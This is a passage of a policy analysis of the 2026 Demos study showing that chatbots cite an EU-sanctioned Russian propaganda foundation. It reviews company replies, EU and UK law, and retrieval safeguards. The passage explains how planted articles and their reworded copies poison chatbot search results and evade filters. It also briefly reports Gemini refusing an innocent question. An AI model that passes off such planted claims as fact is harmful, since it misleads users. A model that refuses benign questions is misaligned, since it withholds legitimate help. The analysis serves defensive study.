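OpenAI and Mistral answered reporters' questions about the Demos study on the record. An unnamed source described Anthropic's position, and Google and xAI had not replied when the first article appeared on 27 July 2026. The replies mainly cover which product Demos tested and which users the companies ban, and barely address why a model would accept a sanctioned organisation as evidence.

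| Company | Outlet | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Euronews | The tested model has been retired and was available only through the API, not in ChatGPT. Dedicated teams disrupt low-credibility or suspected covert influence operations. |
| OpenAI | The Observer | ChatGPT uses a wide range of open sources, cites them transparently and filters harmful content. OpenAI is working on accuracy and on detecting covert campaigns. |
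| Mistral | Euronews | It takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps investing in detection and prevention. The raw models that Demos tested differ from its ready-made agent, Vibe Work. |
| Mistral | The Observer | It takes disinformation extremely seriously and keeps improving its detection and prevention. |
| Anthropic, through an unnamed source | Euronews | It has enforcement systems and a threat intelligence team, and its model presents a wide range of perspectives. |
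| Google and xAI | Euronews | No reply by publication. |

The replies to Euronews are in Nilsson-Julien's article. The replies to The Observer come from InternetUA's summary in Ukrainian, so the original wording may have been fuller. Euronews had not added a reply from Google or xAI by the end of August.

### OpenAI's retired model

OpenAI's first point is fair but limited. Nobody using ChatGPT today gets answers from GPT-4.1 Mini, and a failure in an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

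GPT-4.1 Mini had, however, also been available in ChatGPT. OpenAI added it in May 2025 as the model that free users fell back on after reaching their limit on a larger one, and removed it in February 2026. The claim that the model was available only through the API is accurate if Demos ran its test after that, which seems likely because xAI released Grok 4.20, another tested model, only in early 2026. But for about seven months, ChatGPT used GPT-4.1 Mini while the foundation was under EU sanctions. ChatGPT had its own search tool and safeguards, so the Demos results do not show what those users saw.

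The public could still have used a model that was "only available through its API", since other companies build products on API models. Someone who asked one of those products about Ukrainian meat supplies would have had no reason to know that OpenAI considered the model a product for developers.

Retiring a model also does not change the search results. If the next model receives the same foundation article and the same copies of it, the outcome depends on whether that model is more sceptical, which it may well be. OpenAI could have supported its reply by putting the same allegations to a current model and publishing the answers, since the foundation's articles are public. Neither outlet reports that OpenAI offered such results.

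API customers have some control over sources. Anthropic's search tool for developers, for example, has accepted a list of blocked sites since its launch in 2025. A bank or newspaper that builds a chatbot can block the foundation's site itself, but most customers probably haven't heard of the foundation. It would be more efficient for the AI company to block the site once than for thousands of customers to discover it separately.

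### Open sources and transparent citation

The statement in The Observer is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI told Euronews the study had not tested. The two statements are consistent, but OpenAI did not explain in either one how its API models handle sources.

The second statement does address sources, and its phrase "a wide range of open sources" matches OpenAI's published approach to search. When the company launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, it said any website or publisher could choose to appear in it. This openness helps small publishers and local newspapers, but it also lets in any propaganda site that nobody has excluded.

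Transparent citation helps readers who recognise the source. GPT-4.1 Mini did cite the foundation for the story about human flesh, but the citation probably made the story more convincing. A link to a copy on another site reveals even less. For a citation to protect readers, the answer would also have to explain who runs the source, as ISD recommended in 2025.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's filter for "harmful content" covers propaganda. AI companies often use the phrase for material such as instructions for violence or sexual content involving children. A filter designed for such material may not catch an article that makes a false accusation in the style of a human rights report.

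When OpenAI replied to ISD in October 2025, it distinguished ChatGPT's search results from the underlying model. In July 2026 it instead distinguished ChatGPT from the API. Both distinctions are real, but OpenAI supplies both the model and ChatGPT's search feature, and it also sells a search tool to API customers.

### Mistral's raw models

Mistral told Nilsson-Julien that its raw models leave users free to choose prompts and settings, whereas Vibe Work has built-in reasoning and "context scanning". A raw model is only part of a product like Vibe Work, so Mistral can reasonably object if readers mistake a test of the model for a test of the whole product.

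The objection would be stronger if Mistral's quoted reply had explained what context scanning does. A scan that checks retrieved passages for signs of unreliable publishers might have caught the foundation's article on cryptocurrency mining, but one that only looks for hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, a separate security problem, would have let it through.

The distinction also matters less for Mistral Small 3.2 than for a model that stays on its maker's servers. Anyone can download Mistral Small 3.2, so Mistral can't withdraw or correct the copies, whereas OpenAI can switch off GPT-4.1 Mini for everyone. A company that installed Mistral Small 3.2 last year may keep using it indefinitely, and its customers won't benefit from better safeguards in Vibe Work.

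In January 2025 Mistral signed an agreement with Agence France-Presse, the French news agency, that lets its chatbot draw on the agency's articles. This should help with subjects the agency covers, but it helps less with an invented scandal that no reporter has yet investigated. Developers who download a raw model do not get the articles.

A later test suggests that Mistral's difficulties are not confined to its small models. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, reports high rates of contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in answers by both Mistral Large and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage, so its rates can't be compared with Demos's. Still, anyone who attributes Demos's findings on Mistral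 to the choice of model would also have to explain GDI's result.

### Banning accounts

OpenAI and the source familiar with Anthropic pointed to staff who find and disrupt influence operations. Both companies prohibit customers from running covert influence campaigns with their models, and OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the operations it has shut down, including one linked to the Russian media company Rybar.

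In August 2026, a month after the Demos study, OpenAI banned a group of Russian ChatGPT users who had promoted a think tank called the Burke Institute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the users hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country, and that some researchers the institute listed as affiliates said they had no connection with it.

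OpenAI's report on the case describes posts that criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels focused on Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise the channels' activity in Russian. One channel posed as an American outlet, but its profile was in unidiomatic English.

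These people used ChatGPT to make propaganda. The Demos study concerns propaganda that reaches a model from the web, and the foundation doesn't need an account with any AI company to spread it that way. Its staff can write an article without AI and publish it on their own site. The person who later types the question is an ordinary user whom OpenAI has no reason to ban.

Account bans could still help indirectly. They may slow down an operation that relies on a chatbot to write or translate its articles, though it can switch to a model it downloads and runs itself. Investigators also learn which websites and channels an operation controls. The Burke Institute looks like a research body, much as the foundation looks like a charity, and a search tool could easily treat it as one, but OpenAI now knows that it isn't. If OpenAI's investigators pass the institute's web address to the people who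 run ChatGPT's search, the company can exclude or label the site before it turns up in an answer. Neither reported statement mentions the two teams sharing information in this way.

For the foundation, OpenAI needed no investigators, because the web address had been on the EU's public list for a year.

### Anthropic and the range of perspectives

A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that the company's model presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have a particular viewpoint or agenda. This is the only reply to Euronews that describes how a model should treat a doubtful source, but it does not commit the company to anything because the person was unnamed.

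Presenting a range of perspectives is sensible when people disagree about values or the evidence is mixed, but it is a poor response to a fabricated event. Demos counted an answer as serving the foundation's aims when it set the foundation's story about soldiers' corpses beside a Ukrainian denial and left the reader to decide.

Anthropic's published policy is better than the source's summary of it. The company's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave. It says Claude should be sceptical of material from low-quality or unreliable websites, and that even-handedness does not justify false balance. Under those principles, Claude's answer about the foundation should say plainly that the story is unsupported and who is behind it. The policy is an aim, and the published Demos figures do not show how often Anthropic's model met it.

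### Google and xAI

Companies often don't respond to this kind of research. In 2024 the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to respond to allegations about their conduct, invited OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and others to comment on NewsGuard's first audit. Its *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* records that some did not reply. A company may stay silent because it has no good answer, its lawyers advise it to, or a reporter gave it only a few hours.

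Google could have pointed to an existing policy. In May 2024, after the AI summaries above its search results gave some absurd advice, it acknowledged that data voids were part of the cause and restricted the summaries for some kinds of question. It also said it tried not to show them for hard news. These rules apply to Google's search page, not to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the API model in the Demos study.

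The rules have not solved the problem in search results either. NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that, in a test designed with NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly debunked foreign falsehoods, while AI summaries above search results did worse. In autumn 2026 AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

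xAI has published some of the standing instructions that it gives Grok. The version of July 2025 told the model to look for diverse sources representing all parties when a question concerned current events or disputed claims, and to assume that opinions in the media were biased. A model that follows this literally has a reason to seek out the Russian side of a story and little reason to trust a newspaper more than the foundation. xAI may have changed the text since, and a developer who uses Grok through the API writes the instructions instead. Still, the instruction suggests that Grok's habit of citing Russian sources, which two audits noticed in autumn 2025, may owe something to a choice by xAI as well as to the contents of the web.

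None of the five companies appears to have responded to the study by announcing a change to how its products select or label sources. They may have made changes without announcing them, since adding a site to an exclusion list takes minutes and companies seldom publish such lists, partly because propagandists would use them to see which sites to replace.

### No reply about the sanctions

As reported by Euronews and InternetUA, none of the replies mentions the sanctions, although Euronews's headline does. The reporters may not have asked about the sanctions directly, or may have left out what the companies said about them.

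The companies could reasonably have argued that the asset freeze probably does not prohibit linking to a sanctioned group. But saying so publicly would invite questions about their chatbots' links to RT and Sputnik, which are under a broadcasting ban. It would also mean telling customers that citing a sanctioned propaganda group was lawful, which would be unlikely to reassure them. Talking about disinformation in general avoids both problems.

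The companies can argue about which sites count as propaganda, and many people would rather they did not decide that alone. In the foundation's case, a public authority has already decided by imposing sanctions, and it has given its reasons. GDI considers it acceptable to cite a sanctioned site if the answer clearly identifies the source and puts its claims in context. A company could adopt that rule without making any political judgement of its own.

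### The political response

The European Commission and the national authorities that enforce EU sanctions do not appear to have commented publicly on the Demos findings. The sanctions the EU has added since the findings were published target the people who produce the propaganda and do not specify what an AI company should do when its product retrieves it.

In Britain, Julia Lopez, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, called for safeguards and labels. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, had just been promoted when the study came out. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had given Narayan a seat at cabinet and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

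Narayan's promotion gives AI more weight in government, but the Foreign Office, the Treasury and Ofcom hold most of the relevant powers. His post also spans departments. The government published his October speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), under both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Whether labels are practical depends on what they describe. Labelling text or video as AI-made requires a way to detect it, and the government doubts that a reliable one exists. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 1 December that the government had used this argument to reject such a ban, while members of the House of Lords warned that disinformation was reaching more and more voters. An AI-content label would also not address the Demos findings, because users already know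 that every chatbot answer is AI-made.

Labelling a source as sanctioned is much easier. Software can compare each link with a public register and add a line about who runs the site and why a government sanctioned it. This would catch links to the foundation's own pages but miss copies on unlisted sites. However, if Parliament required labels only for organisations on the British sanctions list, the foundation would probably go unlabelled, because Britain does not appear to have listed it.

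## What Demos recommended and what platform and AI law already requires

The asset freeze probably does not stop a chatbot from citing the foundation, so any duty to treat its material more carefully would have to come from platform and AI law. The EU already imposes such duties on some products. British law covers less, and Demos wants to extend it.

### What Demos asked for

The abstract of *GEO for Geopolitics* in The Living Library gives only the aims of the recommendations to government, AI companies and civil society. They are meant to strengthen Britain's "epistemic security", disrupt hostile information operations and make AI a trusted source of knowledge. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), an earlier Demos report, defines epistemic security as a society's collective ability to produce and use reliable information.

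According to flyingpenguin, the Demos report's harshest critic, it calls for "black-lists" and for extending platform regulation to large language models. Published accounts of the report mention no other specific measures.

AI companies could adopt exclusion lists without a new law. Their software would remove listed addresses from search results before selecting passages for the model. Parliament would have to legislate to make such lists compulsory, and decide who maintains them.

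Parliament would also have to decide whether to extend platform regulation, and Ofcom would presumably enforce the new rules. A company would have to examine how outsiders can manipulate its search tool, choose its own remedies and persuade Ofcom that they were adequate. The rules would not dictate changes to any particular step of retrieval.

Disrupting hostile operations would take effect earlier, on the web itself. D-RAIL, Miller's strategy for disrupting malign influence, described on carlmiller.co, targets specific illicit operations rather than speech in general. In the foundation's case, the British government could use sanctions and criminal law against the people who pay for planted articles or run the fake news sites. A search would then find fewer copies, at least until the operators registered new addresses.

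The abstract doesn't specify any tasks for civil society. Maristany de las Casas was more concrete in 2025. He proposed that AI companies convene working groups to build and regularly update a shared repository of state-attributed sources. Researchers could supply much of the data. He also urged OpenAI and DeepSeek to sign the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation.

Three weeks before the Demos study came out, its co-author Hannah Perry published a wider programme for Andy Burnham's incoming government. *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* (Perry, 2026) asked the prime minister to chair the taskforce himself and called for several new laws. Most of them concern social media and elections, and the article does not mention the foundation. The table combines her main legal proposals with the others.

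| Proposal | Who would act | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion lists (Demos) | AI companies, voluntarily or under a new law | Drops listed pages before the model reads them |
| Regulation of language models (Demos) | Parliament, then Ofcom | Depends on the measures each company chooses |
| Disruption of hostile operations (Demos) | Government, through sanctions and criminal law | Leaves fewer planted pages to find |
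| Shared repository of state-attributed sources (ISD) | AI companies and researchers, by agreement | Supplies data for lists and labels |
| An "Elections Code" in the Online Safety Act (Perry) | Parliament, through the Representation of the People Bill | None directly, because its main aim is to curb threats to candidates |
| A law on chatbots' election errors and bias (Perry) | Parliament | Depends on the wording |
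| Prominence for public interest news (Perry) | Government and Parliament | Could lift news reports in the ranking, if it covered AI search |

Little of this is new for Demos, which called in February 2025 for clearer responsibility within government, new regulation and ways to expose suspected foreign influence in elections (Demos, 2025).

### "Electoral Hallucinations"

Demos made its fullest case for regulating chatbots in a different 2026 report, about errors that did not come from planted falsehoods. On one day before the Scottish Parliament election in May, Demos researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion app Replika, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026).

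Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that 34.1 per cent of the answers contained factual errors, and that the rate varied considerably between services. Some answers gave the wrong election date or voter identification rule. Others invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal.

Voters need photo identification for a UK general election but not for a Scottish Parliament election. The mistake about identification may have arisen because most pages on the subject describe the UK rule. An exclusion list would not help, because those pages are accurate and come from respectable publishers.

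Demos describes a regulatory gap for errors such as a wrong election date. British law gives Ofcom powers over illegal content on certain kinds of service, but a wrong date is not illegal, and a companion app may not be one of those services.

A one-day test cannot show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed overall. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web themselves. That is more reassuring than the one-day test's result, but both can be true, since web searches also mislead people and most of a chatbot's answer may be right even when one detail is wrong. The institute's experiments covered well-known issues, so they provide little evidence about a fabricated story that only the foundation and its imitators have published.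 The companies have also replaced the models the institute used.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on services that the European Commission has designated as very large. For a search engine, the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to the end of September 2025, far above the threshold, although Maristany de las Casas wrote that October that ChatGPT was close to it.

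The Commission had not designated any stand-alone chatbot by the start of 2026, when it was still assessing ChatGPT. It may have done so since, and its public list of designated services would show this. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation.

A chatbot with a search tool fits the Digital Services Act's definition of an online search engine fairly well. The Act defines one as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The preamble to the EU's AI Act adds that a chatbot may qualify if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer, which describes RAG. An answer that ChatGPT writes without searching is harder to fit under the definition.

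Article 34 requires a designated service to assess its "systemic risks" at least once a year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to civic discourse, elections or public security. The assessment must also consider intentional manipulation of the service, a description that fits RAG poisoning almost exactly.

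Under Article 35, the company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, with particular regard for fundamental rights. It might change how its algorithms choose sources. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to take such measures.

Because of the EU's broadcasting ban, RT's articles are probably illegal content when a service distributes them in the EU, so a designated service has to assess that risk directly. The asset freeze on the foundation probably doesn't make its articles illegal. They would fall under risks to civic discourse, where a company has more freedom in how it responds. A company could reasonably remove RT's pages and label the foundation's.

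In September 2026 Reporters Without Borders found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let users in the EU reach and reproduce content from sanctioned Russian state media. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, treats this as a breach of EU sanctions. But the entry is marked as AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is not legal authority. The Reporters Without Borders finding is more useful as evidence of a risk that a designated service would have to assess.

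AI answers inside Google Search are already covered, because the Commission designated Google Search in April 2023 and Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems". In March 2024 the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how their search engines dealt with the risks of generative AI, including false answers. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend that AI answers rely on trustworthy sources where possible and show users the sources used. A company may choose other measures if they work as well.

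Google Search's designation does not cover the Gemini app, which is a separate product. Google may therefore have to assess the risk that the foundation's stories appear above its search results, but not the same risk in a chatbot that runs on similar models. Grok, by contrast, is built into X, a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, mainly because of sexualised images.

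The designation of ChatGPT would probably not have covered GPT-4.1 Mini, the model that Demos tested, because a developer who pays to use it through the API is not using a search engine that OpenAI offers to the public. A company that built a search product on the model would need 45 million EU users of its own to be designated.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act regulates models as well as finished products, but its provisions on manipulation were written for other problems and don't clearly fill that gap.

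Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A company whose chatbot accepts the foundation's claims has not built such a system, because the deception comes from the foundation. A chatbot that Russian operators designed to pose as a neutral news service would fit the ban better, if a prosecutor could also show the harm.

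The transparency rules in Article 50 are also of limited use. They require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated material, but they do not require a chatbot to explain who runs a website that it cites.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider, including "harmful manipulation", which it describes as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter that contains this list.

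The foundation does try to distort beliefs strategically, but the code mainly covers what a model can do, such as argue persuasively or tailor a message to one person. The Demos study concerns which claims a model treats as true. A signatory could interpret the risk broadly and test whether its model relies on planted sources, or interpret it narrowly and test only how persuasive the model is. The Commission would find it hard to object to the narrow interpretation.

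The rules also apply only above a certain scale. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and a small model such as Mistral Small 3.2 probably took fewer. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but it has few rules on this subject to enforce for the cheaper models that most resemble those in the Demos study.

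### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 places duties on "social media companies and search services", in the words of the UK government's statement of priorities for Ofcom. The act does not mention chatbots, but it covers any that fit one of its definitions. Ofcom said in November 2024 that a tool that searches more than one website or database is a search service, and that a tool that lets users share AI-generated content with each other is a user-to-user service, the category that includes social media.

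ChatGPT with web search therefore probably falls under the act, while a companion app that neither searches the web nor lets users share anything may not. The act is again hard to apply to API models, because its duties fall on whoever provides the finished service.

Under the Online Safety Act, search services must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. The duties are strictest for a list of "priority" offences. Before the act passed, Ofcom wrote in a foreword to research on foreign influence in UK search results that the list would include foreign interference, an offence Parliament had just created in the National Security Act 2023.

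A person commits the offence under the National Security Act if they do something prohibited for a foreign power and either intend to interfere in British public life or are reckless about whether they do. The prohibited conduct can include making a false or misleading statement. The Act lists the kinds of interference, such as manipulating how people take part in politics or harming the safety or interests of the UK.

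A chatbot's own mistake does not meet this test, because neither the model nor the company is acting for Russia, but a page the chatbot retrieves might. If the foundation published a false story about a British candidate on the Kremlin's behalf, the article could be priority illegal content, and a search service would have to reduce the risk of showing it. The story about Ukrainian cryptocurrency mines is a weaker case, because it does not obviously interfere with anything in Britain.

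The company would also have to judge whether there is a link to a foreign power. The test under the Online Safety Act is whether there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the author's state of mind. That is very difficult to judge for an anonymous site, but for the foundation, a British company could rely on the EU's published finding of a link to the Russian government.

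A UK parliamentary committee discussed generative AI in a 2025 report on misinformation and dealt separately with the deliberate and the inadvertent creation of misleading content. The foundation's stories belong partly to both categories, because the chatbot inadvertently repeats the foundation's deliberate deception.

In February 2026 the government announced it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to bring all AI chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content. This would cover companion apps but would not make false statements illegal. In July Perry was still asking for legislation on chatbot hallucinations about elections, which suggests that Demos did not think the government's plan was enough.

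She also wanted ministers to clarify how election law applies to AI-generated false claims. It has long been an offence in Britain to publish a false statement about a candidate's personal character in order to affect an election. An invented expenses scandal might qualify, but a chatbot company isn't trying to affect the result, so a prosecution would probably fail.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) shares some of Demos's concerns. It warns that chatbots are rapidly becoming a mainstream way to get political information, while several public bodies with unclear mandates share responsibility for elections and online safety. Full Fact's *The Elections Bill* argues for using that bill against misinformation and cites a 2024 Electoral Commission survey in which voters ranked misinformation as their second-highest concern about elections, after media bias.

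### Lists, labels and ranking

None of these laws specifies what a chatbot should do with a doubtful page. Companies' main options are to exclude it, label it or rank it below better sources. All three work reasonably well on the foundation's own site and much less well on copies.

In the invented example about cryptocurrency mines, a search returned five pages: a newspaper article, an energy agency's report, the foundation's "investigation" and two copies of it. An exclusion list with the foundation's address removes only the original investigation. The accusation still appears twice in the search results, on sites that appear to be independent, but the page that named the foundation is gone. The user could get the same false claim and be less likely to discover its source.

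The list could also include the copying sites, and GDI has proposed a "dynamic" list to keep up with them, but the maintainers would always be a little behind. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) counted at least 69 individuals and 17 entities in or around Russian media under EU sanctions by March 2026, yet their material was still circulating through the Pravda sites.

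Software could also look for copied text. A common method splits each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs that two articles share by the total number of distinct runs across both. The result is close to 1 for a reprint and close to 0 for unrelated articles, but it is also close to 0 for a translation or for an article that an AI tool has thoroughly reworded, as CopyCop's tools do with news stories. Comparing articles by meaning would catch more of these. It would also catch fact-checks, which describe the same claim to refute it, so a second check would have to determine whether the article endorses the claim.

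Labels based on a sanctions register also miss the copies, and readers may then trust the copies more. In experiments published in 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. A company could reduce this effect by labelling the claim instead of the link, with a note that it began with a sanctioned organisation. To do that, the company would need to trace the story to its origin.

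Ranking by quality works better against unknown copies, because a new site with no record of accurate reporting scores badly even if nobody has identified its owner. In the example, the newspaper and the energy agency would come first. The software may still use the three bad pages, because it picks passages that match the question and only those pages mention officials running secret mines. The system therefore also needs a minimum quality score, below which it ignores a page however well it matches. The model could then describe the damage to the power grid and say that it found no reliable evidence for the accusation.

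Quality scores also have weaknesses. A story that Storm-1516 places in an established African newspaper benefits from that newspaper's reputation. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* cites 2023 research on how pro-Kremlin pseudo-think tanks, such as the Strategic Culture Foundation, featured in manipulated search results. A site that looks like a research institute may score well for the same reason that it fools readers. A strict minimum score would also exclude some honest local papers and small publishers, particularly in languages with few large news outlets.

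| What the system finds | Exclusion list | Label | Ranking with a minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's own page | Removes it | Warns the reader | Usually removes it |
| A copy on an obscure site | Misses it unless the site is listed | Misses it unless the site is listed | Usually removes it |
| A planted article in an established newspaper | Misses it | Misses it | Probably lets it through |
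| A new story from an unknown account | Misses it | Misses it | Usually removes it until a trusted outlet repeats it |
| No page, because the model learned the claim in training | Has no effect | Has nothing to label | May help, if good pages contradict the claim |

The fake video about the Texas candidate James Talarico shows how little time there may be to respond. It appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. No list of known propaganda sites could have included such a new source.

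A company can combine ranking, labels and exclusion. For the foundation, ranking with a minimum score would deal with most copies, and a label would be enough when a user asks about the organisation. For RT and other outlets under an EU broadcasting ban, exclusion is safer in the EU.

### Mistakes and lost evidence

Any of these filters will sometimes block something it shouldn't. *Whose Safety?* (Isackson, June 2026) describes how Gemini refused to answer an innocent question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a match. We can't tell from one refusal which rule caused it, and it may have had nothing to do with Russia. But ISD had praised Gemini in 2025 for refusing loaded questions about Ukraine. A filter that reacts to the subject of a question will block both innocent and loaded questions, which is a reason to filter sources instead.

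Excluding sources can also do harm, because people who study propaganda need to find it. GDI points out that a citation lets readers investigate further. A fact-checker who asks a chatbot what the foundation has published about Moldova needs the foundation's own pages, and a strict exclusion list would leave them with second-hand descriptions or, worse, unlabelled copies.

Companies could avoid much of this by letting the system retrieve the foundation's pages as evidence of what the foundation claims, but not as evidence that the claims are true. This is harder to build than a simple block because the model has to distinguish the two uses. In the EU, this approach would probably be lawful for the foundation's pages but riskier for RT's.

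### Who decides what a chatbot may read

Using a list based on sanctions means the company doesn't have to make political judgements, but it gives governments influence over lawful speech. The Council of the EU listed the foundation without a trial, although the foundation can challenge the decision in court. If every AI company treated an asset freeze as a reason to exclude a site, the freeze would have much the same effect as a content ban that the Council never adopted.

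Other governments also blacklist outlets. Russia has declared Meduza and The Insider "undesirable organisations", which makes it an offence to take part in their work. These two outlets have done some of the best reporting on Storm-1516 and the foundation, but a company that promised to exclude every source blacklisted by any government would have to remove them. To follow Brussels and not Moscow, a company would need a principled reason, such as whether the government publishes its evidence and lets an independent court review it.

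Sanctions also cover only some of the states that try to influence chatbots. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, reports that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing American opinion, and that some of its money has funded articles meant for chatbots to pick up. Western governments are unlikely to sanction an ally for this. Ranking by quality treats such articles more consistently, because an anonymous article scores badly whichever government paid for it, but someone still has to decide how articles are scored.

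The organisations that compile such lists have become political targets. In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Clare Melford, the head of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. An American AI company that bought its list from such an organisation could expect trouble with the US government, but if it used no list, it might have to explain why to the European Commission.

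### The report's funder

flyingpenguin makes the objection about state power personal. The blog says that Will Perrin funded the Demos study. Perrin helped to devise the "duty of care" on which the Online Safety Act is based, and by the blog's account he also managed the white paper that led to Ofcom's creation, chaired the coalition that campaigned for the act and advises a network that works on its implementation. The blogger accuses him of paying for unproven claims in order to "push state censorship".

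Neither Perrin nor Demos appears to have replied in public. If the account of his career is right, Perrin has long been committed to this kind of regulation, and readers should know that when they weigh a proposal to extend it. The blog gives no evidence that he chose the questions, changed the results or would profit from a new law. His views also have no bearing on whether a model cited the foundation as proof that Ukrainians were eating human flesh.

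Funding is a poor guide to the reliability of the other studies as well. ISD, which also recommended exclusion lists, praised Google's chatbot, Gemini, in a study that acknowledges the European Media and Information Fund. Google had pledged €25 million to that fund. The pledge does not make the praise wrong, and anyone who doubts the praise can put ISD's published questions to Gemini.

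## Advice to readers on spotting Kremlin narratives in chatbot answers

No filter catches every copy of a propaganda story, so AI companies rely on readers to do some of the checking. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports two companies' responses to a test of their products. Microsoft said it encourages users to review sources for accuracy. Google objected that many of the answers marked as failures had given people useful context and links.

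In June 2024, after NewsGuard's first audit, its co-chief executive Steven Brill advised readers in Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) not to trust most chatbots on news for the time being. The evidence has changed since then. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 false stories to six chatbots, which debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left a story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI tools when looking for sources outside his field.

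Telling everyone to avoid chatbots is also no longer realistic. About one in ten Americans already gets news from them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in Andreyeva's *Taming the Machines*.

Much of the published guidance is for journalists, companies and public authorities rather than readers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a column from October 2026, urges journalists to keep their reporting rigorous and to work with technology companies. A November study from NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga makes recommendations to companies and public authorities. Readers can adopt a few habits: opening the links, looking up the source, wording questions neutrally, asking for opposing evidence, comparing answers in different languages and checking an established outlet. Each helps against only some of the ways the foundation's stories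 get into chatbot answers.

### Opening the link

Readers can open a link to check whether the page supports the answer. In Google's AI Overviews, the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims, according to research from Washington University in St. Louis described by NPR. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Chatbots may also combine pieces of information into a wrong result, which DW says experts call confabulation.

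But an answer that accurately summarises one of the foundation's articles passes this check, because the article does make the accusation. With propaganda, who published the article matters more than whether the answer matches it.

Chatbots seldom tell readers that a source they cite is hostile state media. The Riga study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 AI answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), only 5.4 per cent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

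Sometimes there is no link to open, because the model learned the claim in training. Columbia Journalism Review columnist Anika Collier Navaroli calls this loss of sources "a journalist's worst nightmare". A reader can still check the claim, though it takes longer. Asking the chatbot where it got the claim is a poor way to check, because it may search for a page that matches what it has already written.

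A link to a propaganda site does not prove that the answer is wrong, either, as Re:Baltica's test showed.

### Looking up the source

A site's name does little to reveal that it is a Russian front. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* mentions two fronts that chatbots had failed to recognise, the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". Most readers outside Boston or Flagstaff would probably miss them too. It is better to search for what others have written about a site, because its own "About us" page will repeat the false identity.

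The site's archive can also show signs of a fake. Navaroli describes a fake think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a byline. No real research institute publishes that quickly, though a missing byline means little by itself, since *The Economist* rarely uses them.

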